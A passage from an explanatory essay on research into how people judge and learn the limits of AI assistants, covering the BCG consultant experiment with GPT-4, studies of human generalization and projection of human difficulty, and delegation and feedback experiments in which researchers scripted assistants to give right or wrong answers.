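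On the product tasks, people who copied more of GPT-4's output got better grades. The same habit would hurt their performance on the brand case, where the overview group also finished almost five minutes sooner than the other AI users. The practice session could have encouraged copying. If GPT-4 handled the sales-channel problem well, people saw it succeed on a very similar task just before they started the brand case, which BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

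Because the session combined a lesson in prompting with a warning, the experiment can't show what the warning would have done alone. It does cast doubt on the idea that a general warning is enough. The view that users fail because they can't see the limit doesn't fully explain the result either, because the trainers had told these consultants roughly where it was. The consultants had no way to tell that this particular answer was wrong except by reading the interviews closely, which is work they may have hoped GPT-4 would save them.

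### One task, chosen to make GPT-4 fail

The brand case was the experiment's only task outside the frontier, and its designers chose it because GPT-4 got it wrong. Some loss of accuracy was close to inevitable, since most people could solve the problem and some of them would rely on the AI's wrong answer. The experiment showed how large that loss was among capable people with a reason to get the answer right.

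The experiment can't show how often such tasks come up in consulting. According to the working paper, the team needed several attempts to find one because GPT-4 "proved surprisingly capable". If failures like this were rare, a consultant who used GPT-4 for everything might have lost little over the course of a year. But rare failures also give people few chances to learn where they occur. The designers had a good idea of where to look, since they expected language models to struggle with weighing interviews against figures. They still had to test repeatedly to find a suitable task, which ordinary users don't do before asking for help.

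Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the single task "an inherent limitation", but argue that even one hard problem beyond the AI's abilities can do disproportionate damage when people rely too heavily on the AI. To show that their tasks are realistic, they cite a senior partner who described them as close to the consultants' daily work, and a survey of 11 managing directors and partners, which confirmed that the tasks draw on skills that matter for hiring and promotion at BCG. One realistic example is enough to prove that access to an AI can make competent people less accurate, but it doesn't prove that such harm is typical or that nobody could have foreseen it.

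There is also little evidence that the two sets of tasks seem equally difficult, beyond the designers' intention to make them comparable in complexity. The scores can't confirm that the designers succeeded, because graders marked the product tasks for quality and the brand case as right or wrong. The researchers' preregistered plan set out their outcomes and main analyses but did not mention a jagged frontier, so the results fit that idea but did not test a prediction made beforehand.

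Seeing the limit means relying on an AI more where it is right than where it is wrong. In the earlier example with two kinds of question, this means r(A) is well above r(B). Measuring the difference requires people who do both kinds of task, but each consultant did only one set, so nobody had the chance to accept GPT-4's ideas for shoes and reject its advice on brands. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI can help and harm the same professionals within a single piece of work. The brand case is one example, since writing a persuasive note was within GPT-4's abilities and choosing the brand was not.

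Users may even have made some distinction between the two tasks. In the product arm, the typical answer was nearly a copy of GPT-4's text. In the brand arm, the calculation above implies that under a quarter of users adopted GPT-4's conclusion. The comparison is loose, because a person can copy an AI's sentences while choosing a different brand, and GPT-4 may not have picked the wrong brand every time.

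The researchers also never asked the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail. To test this directly, they would have had to describe a range of tasks, ask people how likely GPT-4 was to get each one right, and compare the estimates with the results. The closest questions in the survey before the experiment were about how familiar people were with AI tools and how far AI could automate their jobs. Controlling for those answers hardly changed the findings, but a general attitude to AI is different from a belief about one task. The experiment therefore measured misplaced reliance directly but beliefs about the frontier only indirectly. The same wrong answer could come from a consultant who was sure that GPT-4 was right, one who had doubts but wanted to finish, or one who objected until GPT-4's replies persuaded her.

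### Whether novices would do worse

Consultants' failure to avoid these errors partly supports the view that people with less knowledge will do even worse. A novice has fewer ways to notice that an answer is wrong, so she is unlikely to be better at spotting errors in a business case than people trained to solve one.

How much accuracy she would lose also depends on how well she would have done alone. Suppose again that the AI is always wrong, and let c be a person's accuracy without it. If she adopts its answer with probability s, she loses s × c. For the consultants, s was about 0.23 on average and c was 0.845, which gives the 19-point loss. A novice who picked one of the three brands at random would have a c of one third. If she adopted the AI's answer as often as the consultants did, she would lose only 8 points. She would have to adopt it 58% of the time to lose as much as they did.

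She might well rely on it that often, but the experiment provides no estimate for people like her because it tested only tasks that workers could do by themselves. The BCG Henderson Institute points this out in introducing a later experiment on tasks beyond workers' skills. If the novice would otherwise have asked a consultant, her c also changes to the consultant's 84.5%, and she would lose all of it by relying entirely on an AI that was wrong.

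The participants were early in their careers, and about half had been at BCG for a year or less. Differences among them give the inference some support, since Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered performance on the brand case at every level of starting skill. Even the best performers did 17% worse in relative terms than similar people without it, and the effect tended to be larger for those who started out weaker. But the weakest participant had still passed BCG's selection process, so someone with no business training would be far outside the range the experiment covered.

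The results for new employees look like more direct evidence, but they answer a different question. Consultants with a year or less at BCG chose the right brand 11.8 points less often than the others. This figure comes from a regression that, in simplified form, is

accuracy = constant + β·(has GPT-4) + γ·(short tenure) + other factors.

The 11.8 points are γ, the difference between newer and longer-serving consultants after allowing for which condition they were in. The estimate combines people who had GPT-4 with people who did not, so newer consultants may have found the case harder with or without it. Testing whether GPT-4 hurt them more would require another term, δ·(has GPT-4 × short tenure), which the published regression doesn't include. Short tenure is also a poor measure of inexperience, because someone who joined BCG after ten years at another firm would count as new. The same regression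 puts native English speakers about 10 points below everyone else, which likewise doesn't show that GPT-4 is more misleading in one's first language.

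## The view that people misjudge AI by treating it as a person

The BCG experiment recorded what consultants did with GPT-4 but not where they expected it to fail. Other researchers have asked people to predict where an AI will fail, and the answers suggest that users have expectations about its limits. The second view is that these expectations mislead users because they come from experience with people. A person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add two numbers, so a user who sees an AI solve the equation trusts it to add.

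Treating an AI as a person can cause harm this way only if people judge the AI by what humans find hard, and if human difficulty is a poor guide to where the AI fails. The evidence about how people judge AI is fairly good, but the evidence about where AI fails comes largely from models that are now out of date.

### From one answer to the next question

A user who has seen a few of an AI's answers has to infer from them how it will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule she follows her human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), her belief that model f will get question x right after she has seen its answer to question x′.

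These beliefs affect how well an AI performs in use. When a benchmark measures average accuracy, each question's share p(x) is the same for every model. Outside a test, people choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), question x's share of the questions that people give to model f. They define human-deployed performance as the sum of

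h(x|f)·t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A model that can answer every question another model can, and more, can't score lower on a fixed test, but it can score lower when people choose which questions to give it. To put numbers on an example from Vafa and colleagues, suppose a user has ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, which students normally learn last. One model can do only arithmetic. The user works this out and gives it only the ten arithmetic questions, and it scores 100%. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user sees it handle multivariable calculus, assumes it can do the rest, and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right, a score of 67%.

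It isn't clear from the percentages alone which model is better for her, because the second gave her twice as many right answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses α points, and a question she doesn't give the model earns nothing. She then scores 20 − 10α points with the second model and 10 with the first. The more capable model leaves her worse off only if α is above 1, meaning a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

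Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, as long as the stronger one makes some mistakes and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, hypothetical people give the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Real people might never choose so badly, so the researchers surveyed people to find out how they generalise.

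### How people generalised from one answer

The survey collected 18,972 judgements from people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model.

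In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. After each stage of the survey, Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. As a result, the final collection contains far more related questions than a random sample would.

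People's changes of mind followed a pattern. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified the one that did about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right reached 60% accuracy, and GPT-4, given ten examples, reached 64%.

According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, and a right answer has a 32% chance. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. People hardly change their minds about whether a model can handle complex chemistry when it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to change them when it gets that question wrong. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". This reasoning makes sense for a person, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such readings of the data do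 not hold in every case.

The same reasoning misled people about Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. Its correct answer to an economics question about household spending made people more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one question but failed an almost identical one.

People might generalise in the same way about any machine, so this does not yet show that they were treating the model as a person. A smaller study by the same researchers comes closer to showing it. They used only school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, and told participants that the answers came from AI systems or from people, but not which. They then compared participants' beliefs with the actual results for 585 pairs of questions. Participants were correct more often when a person had answered,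 both when they were confident of a right answer and when they expected a mistake. Language models did not clearly succeed more often when participants were more confident of a right answer. The participants' way of generalising therefore suited people better than it suited AI, although the human answers came from only 15 people.

### Whether stronger models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's beliefs about the models matched the models' results. If a person gives an answer a chance b of being right, the score counts b when it is right and α·(1 − b) when it is wrong. As in the calculus example, α is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. The researchers divide the total by its highest possible value, so the score lies between 0 and 1. For a given α, relying on the AI is worthwhile only when b is at least α/(1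 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

| Score at a threshold of | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, leading them to overuse the models when mistakes have serious consequences.

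The reversal is weak evidence for that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. Scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so they mean roughly that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People's beliefs are also estimates, which the researchers made using BERT for a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

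GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold doesn't show that people understood it better, either. Someone who gave every model a 60% chance of being right on every question would score 0.4 + 0.2 × the model's accuracy. That is 0.56 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.47 for one that is right 35% of the time, close to the published scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca. The scores in the first row could therefore be about the same even if people had no idea which questions a model would get right.

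### Ability and difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) offers a more specific account of how people generalise. In its "ability model", people assume that the chance of succeeding at a task rises with the ability of whoever attempts it and falls with the task's difficulty. They treat success on a hard task as stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. School examiners use statistical models with the same properties to estimate students' ability.

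For example, suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. She believes a strong solver gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. Before seeing any results, she therefore gives the AI a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. After seeing one result, she can revise that estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

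| What she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Chance it solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 20% | 28% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 54% | 42% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

These are reasonable conclusions as long as the problems she calls easy are easy for the AI too. Human projection enters when she uses human difficulty to decide. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that she perceives as

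λ·(human difficulty) + (1 − λ)·(AI difficulty),

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, she assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI. One mistake on a problem that a child could solve then lowers her opinion of everything else it does in mathematics, even if that problem happened to be hard for the AI.

The ability model may also explain why most random pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues changed nobody's mind. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics, but not in literature.

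### Predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to test whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems humans do, so they needed tasks where human difficulty did not predict an AI's success. They gave adults on Prolific 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and collected an average of about 41 answers per problem. The adults got about 95% of the easiest tenth right and 21% of the hardest tenth. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got 82% right overall and failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

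The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other.

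On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, almost exactly its real accuracy. But their predictions fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while its accuracy hardly changed, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. People can therefore judge an AI's average accuracy well and still misjudge where it is reliable.

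For every 10 points of human difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. People may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux think part of the gap arose because people expected ChatGPT to be better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for a person fell by 3.5 points, close to the drop for ChatGPT. Participants may have thought of ChatGPT as something like a gifted person.

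Participants also changed their minds as the ability model predicts. Each saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem that was easy or hard for people, then revised a prediction about a different, hard problem. A success raised their confidence more if the first problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the first problem was easy. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large after a success as after a failure.

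Dreyfuss and Raux report that participants' predictions explained 39% of the variation in human results but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison makes the predictions about ChatGPT look worse than they were, because the human result for each problem is an average over dozens of people, which evens out luck, while ChatGPT's is a single right or wrong answer. A fairer comparison is how much the results rose with the predictions, and by that measure the predictions still carried very little information about ChatGPT. When participants rated the chance of a correct answer 10 percentage points higher, people's success rate was 5.8 points higher, but ChatGPT's was only 0.6 points higher.

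Whether projection is a mistake also depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. Participants had wrongly expected nearly the same decline from ChatGPT, so their beliefs about difficulty would have been fairly accurate for Bard.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. A typical user knows very little about how an AI works or what it was trained on, so what she knows about people may be a reasonable starting point. She could avoid the error by judging each kind of task separately, but she would then need to see many more answers before she could rely on the AI for anything.

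### Sixty rounds of delegation

Judging AI by what people find difficult is a reasonable starting point and does little harm if experience soon corrects the mistakes, but Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that experience may not correct them if a person projects human difficulty onto AI completely. Suppose she has one kind of task that people find easy and another that they find hard, and she gives the AI only the hard kind. If it does better than people, she concludes that it is more able than they are, so she gives it the easy kind too. If it does worse, she stops using it. She therefore never settles on using it for only one kind, even when that would be best. Once she has stopped, she sees no more of its answers, so she gets no new evidence that could change her mind.

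To test this, the researchers had people delegate 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. After each choice, participants learned whether the answer was right. Half the problems were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard, with people getting 23% right. The AI got 66% of both kinds right. At the end, participants chose between a person and the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

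| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a humanlike logo, whose sample answer appeared as if someone were typing it. Others saw the same AI as a "black box", with neutral descriptions and no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

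The test shows that a humanlike presentation can increase overreliance. But in this case, relying on the AI for everything lowered scores by only 1.2 right answers out of 20, because the AI was not far behind people on the easy problems. Refusing it altogether would have lowered them by 4.3.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that a neutral presentation improves decisions comes from this version of the experiment, which had only 117 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point gap runs from about 4 to 35 points. It was also the researchers' second attempt. *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), the plan registered before the experiment, predicted that a humanlike AI would lead more people to use it for everything and fewer to make the best choice. The first sample, with 309 people, confirmed only the first prediction. Many participants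 seemed to have misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux recruited a new sample and labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". In that sample, the best choice was more common with the black box.

It is also uncertain whether the black box worked by reducing projection. Before the first round, participants expected Morgan to get 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones right, and the black box to get 75% and 63%. The gap between easy and hard was about the same for both, but participants had less confidence in the black box overall. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect after adjusting for these initial beliefs. In the first sample, they also found that participants' beliefs about the two sets of problems were less closely linked for the black box, as their explanation predicts.

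By the end of the 60 rounds, participants gave Morgan a 71% chance of solving easy problems and a 70% chance of solving hard ones. On average, the feedback had removed their false belief that Morgan would do worse on the hard problems. But participants thought people got only 72% of the easy problems right, below the true 78%, so they saw Morgan and people as about equally good at them. Some of the remaining overreliance may have come from underestimating people. Since more than half of Morgan's users made the best choice, most people evidently did not project human difficulty onto Morgan as completely as the theory's extreme case assumes.

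### Mistakes that no reasonable person would make

People can also project human traits other than difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one of these with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a list and shows the prepared answer, which the site's staff have already checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else.

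Some of these failures are easier to understand than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux collected real conversations, asked parents to rate them, and then chose five pairs of conversations in which users asked the same thing and got equally unhelpful answers, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other.

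In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three good answers from Dewey and then two bad ones. The bad answers were more reasonable mistakes for 451 parents and less reasonable ones for 454. The unreasonable mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

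Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain the difference between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people hold strange mistakes against an AI, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. A parent who has seen only two bad answers might reasonably suspect a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food of having other serious faults. Dreyfuss and Raux reply that most of Dewey's answers are very useful, and that its matching system measures similarity differently from how people do.

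The effect on later use is less certain than the effect on beliefs. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of parents in the reasonable group (about 15 people) asked Dewey a question, compared with 1.3% (about 6) in the unreasonable group.

The mathematics and parenting experiments suggest that human projection can cause both overreliance and underreliance. Someone who sees an AI solve hard problems may trust it too much with easy ones, as Morgan's users did, while someone who sees it make a bizarre mistake may give up a tool that would usually have helped.

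### When errors on easy tasks did not put people off

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do, an AI that fails on easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and found no clear difference.

Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The researchers arranged for the tool to make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth,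 so someone who expected it to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones. If difficulty made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would appear in about 16% of experiments like this one.

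This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents. The estimate and its margin of error allow for a gap of up to about 3 cents, which is as much as people reduced their bids after seeing two more mistakes. Difficulty did affect some other results. Participants who saw mistakes on easy diagrams became less optimistic about how useful AI would be to them. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five mistakes on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but it remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

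The paper explains the overall result by distinguishing alignment, which is how well an AI's limits match what a user expected, from clarity, which is how sure the user is of where those limits lie. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a human's, since it can multiply huge numbers but can't read a sentence, yet people use it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do. A user needs only a few examples to understand an AI's limits when they match her expectations. She can still learn limits she didn't expect if the pattern is easy to see or she has enough experience.

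The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, which grouped the mistakes at one end, and then saw a summary. A tool that failed on simple diagrams was surprising but about as predictable as one that failed on complex ones. People in the mathematics study saw only one of ChatGPT's results before revising their predictions, so they had to rely mostly on their expectations. Projection may therefore matter most when someone has seen little of an AI's work or when its failures follow no visible pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing this by linking errors to something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making the errors random.

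Average bids also can't show whether people relied on the tool selectively. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and her average might have stayed the same. The main tests compared how much people were willing to use the tool overall, not whether they used it where it was reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that people's predictions of AI performance track how hard tasks are for humans.

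### When human difficulty is a useful guide

Judging an AI as if it were a person misleads users only where people and AI find different tasks difficult, and whether they do varies by subject. *An Exam for Active Observers* provides the strongest recent evidence of a difference, using 85 visual puzzles that people found easy. GPT-5.5 failed every example of 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle was solved by all six models. A user who expected an AI to do well at whatever people find easy would have been badly wrong about these tasks in 2026.

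People who expect an AI to struggle where a person would are likely to be right about some everyday reasoning questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about cause and effect. People got only 71% right on average, and the questions they found hard also tended to be hard for the models. Small changes in wording often caused both to fail. *SciPredict* (2026) found something similar when it asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. A non-expert might not be able to make those ratings, so the pattern is more useful to a scientist.

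*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives a reason to expect human intuitions to fail in other cases. People rely on abilities that current AI models often lack, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. In one of its examples, a model that kept proposing impossible chess positions could have written a short program to check them, since it was good at coding and had already loaded the necessary software. Observers who see the coding skill assume the model also has the judgement to use it, because a person usually would. The argument explains how intuitions can fail but does not measure how often they do.

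The findings about particular AI systems have therefore aged more than the findings about people. The finding that ChatGPT was about as accurate on hard mathematics problems as on easy ones comes from a 2023 version, and the comparison between GPT-4 and smaller models dates from 2024 or earlier. Neither shows how well a task's difficulty for people predicts a current model's mistakes. People's tendency to expect success on easy tasks, and to draw strong conclusions from failures on them, does not depend on which model they were judging.

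But projection may weaken as people become more familiar with AI. Only 24% of those who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics results in late 2023 said they had interacted with AI in any capacity, and many more people have used it since. In the diagram experiment, the clearest reaction to easy mistakes came from those who followed AI least, although people who follow AI news could differ from others in many other ways. That experiment also can't show whether familiarity weakens projection because it used a different task and measured willingness to use a tool instead of predictions about each answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines the related question of whether people carry their beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one kind of task to another.

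## The view that users can learn the limits from practice

The third view is that people who use an assistant every day will gradually learn from its answers which tasks to hand over, however poor their first guesses were. In the mathematics study, people revised their predictions after seeing ChatGPT attempt a single problem, and a daily user sees hundreds of answers. Several experiments support this view, including the 60-round delegation test. However, participants in that test found out after every decision whether the answer was right, and they had only two kinds of problem to tell apart.

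### Limits that are easy to learn

An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. (The reliability frontier also depends on how well the user would do alone.) Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how three properties affect people's understanding of such a boundary:

- Parsimony is how simply one can state the boundary. "It fails on photos taken at night" is simpler than "it fails on photos taken at night in the rain, unless there are street lamps".
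- Stochasticity is how far errors depend on chance. An AI might fail on every night photo or only on some of them.
- Dimensionality is the number of features that a user might have to consider in each case.

According to the summary in *Using Mental Models AI Transparency*, people formed an accurate picture of the AI when the boundary between what it got right and wrong was simple, its errors were consistent and the cases had few features. Their decisions with the AI also improved.

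If darkness always made an AI fail, a user who suspected darkness could rule it out after one success on a night photo. If darkness made it fail only half the time, one success would be weak evidence against her suspicion. More features also mean more possible explanations for a mistake. With three yes-or-no features, there are 6 possible rules that use one feature and 12 that combine two. With ten features, there are 20 of the first kind and 180 of the second.

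The experiment predates ChatGPT by three years, and language models do badly on all three counts. Nobody has a short description of where they fail, rewording a request can turn a success into a failure, and a written request has more features than anyone could list. The optimists' best reply is that users may not need to know exactly where an AI fails if they can learn how reliable it is on each broad type of task.

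### One assistant, three kinds of task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested this kind of learning on 240 US adults. They were given ten questions of each of three kinds, in varying order: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI. After each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

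The accuracy levels are artificial. Each grammar question had only two possible answers, and the AI's accuracy on these was below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers wanted three clearly different levels that roughly matched how hard such tasks had been for real models.

To measure how quickly people learned, they compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes, which is

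(result − belief so far) / (n + t).

Here the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen, including the latest. The number n measures how firmly someone holds her starting belief, counted in imaginary earlier answers. The researchers estimated n by asking people how one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

Suppose a user initially believes that the AI is 70% reliable and gives that belief the weight of ten observations (n = 10). After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate by 0.7/11, or about 6 points. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rule requires, which would be 3 points here. If this user saw the AI get three of ten grammar questions right, her estimate would fall to 50% under Bayes' rule but only to 60% with half-sized steps, while the true figure was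 30%.

People may have learned somewhat faster than this suggests. The estimate of n depends on answers to hypothetical questions, and many of those answers failed the researchers' consistency checks. Errors in n would tend to make learning look slower than it was. However, the results were similar when the researchers used looser checks.

Participants also acted on their beliefs. When their estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating the next question were about 20% higher. When their confidence in themselves was 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were about 14% lower, after allowing for their belief about the AI. They delegated least on grammar, where the AI was worst. The BCG experiment could not measure this selective reliance. Feedback may not be the only cause, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and participants may have felt more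 able to judge a sentence than to plan a trip.

Lessons from one task could do harm if people applied them to another. The researchers report that people whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. They conclude that users form a general impression of an assistant and carry it from task to task. But people who are optimistic about AI would give higher figures for every task even if they carried nothing over. The link almost vanished when the researchers compared each person's beliefs only with that person's other beliefs. That comparison probably understates the link, though, because each person changed tasks only twice.

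The random order of the tasks provides better evidence because it is unrelated to people's temperaments. Each additional 10 points of actual accuracy on one task raised people's starting belief about the next by about 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% right would start only about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% right. People carried some lessons over, but they mostly judged each new task separately. This helps the optimists' case, since users can't learn separate limits if every success or failure changes their opinion of the whole system.

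### Learning with and without the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran one experiment with ground-truth feedback and a nearly identical one without it. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

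In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of these four. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question she had been unsure about. Half the students had been right about that question, so the assistant was wrong in half of these conversations. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and saw the correct one. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same but never saw the correct answers.

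Because these two experiments took place at different times, the researchers ran a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. About half the students had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how often students who had conversations ended up choosing the assistant's answer to the last question.

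| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. When students got no feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference. The 10-point gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Bare hints were less persuasive but showed the same pattern. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

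Students trusted the assistant from the start. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online and GPT-5 as the assistant, people who disagreed with it in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time. Feedback mattered mainly because it exposed failures, but people sometimes kept relying on the assistant even after seeing them. In the first experiment, 61% of students followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, because they were so unsure of their own.

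Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-right assistant as making fewer mistakes. But rejecting a bad argument did not make them warier of the assistant on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable. Students who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, although those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

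These results probably understate what a well-informed user could learn without feedback. In ordinary life, she can notice how often an AI agrees with her. If she is right with probability c and the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on a two-option question with probability

c·a + (1 − c)·(1 − a).

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 82% of questions, but with a 50%-accurate one on only half. A user who is right 50% of the time will agree with the AI on half the questions, however accurate it is. Jones and colleagues created that situation in the first four conversations by choosing two questions each student had got right and two she had got wrong. They note that in earlier experiments, where advisers gave simpler advice such as numerical estimates, people sometimes learned who was reliable without feedback. Their result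 therefore applies best to a novice whose answers are close to guesses. She could test the AI on a subject she knows well, but its record there may not hold for the subject she needs help with.

### Learning a record or learning a boundary

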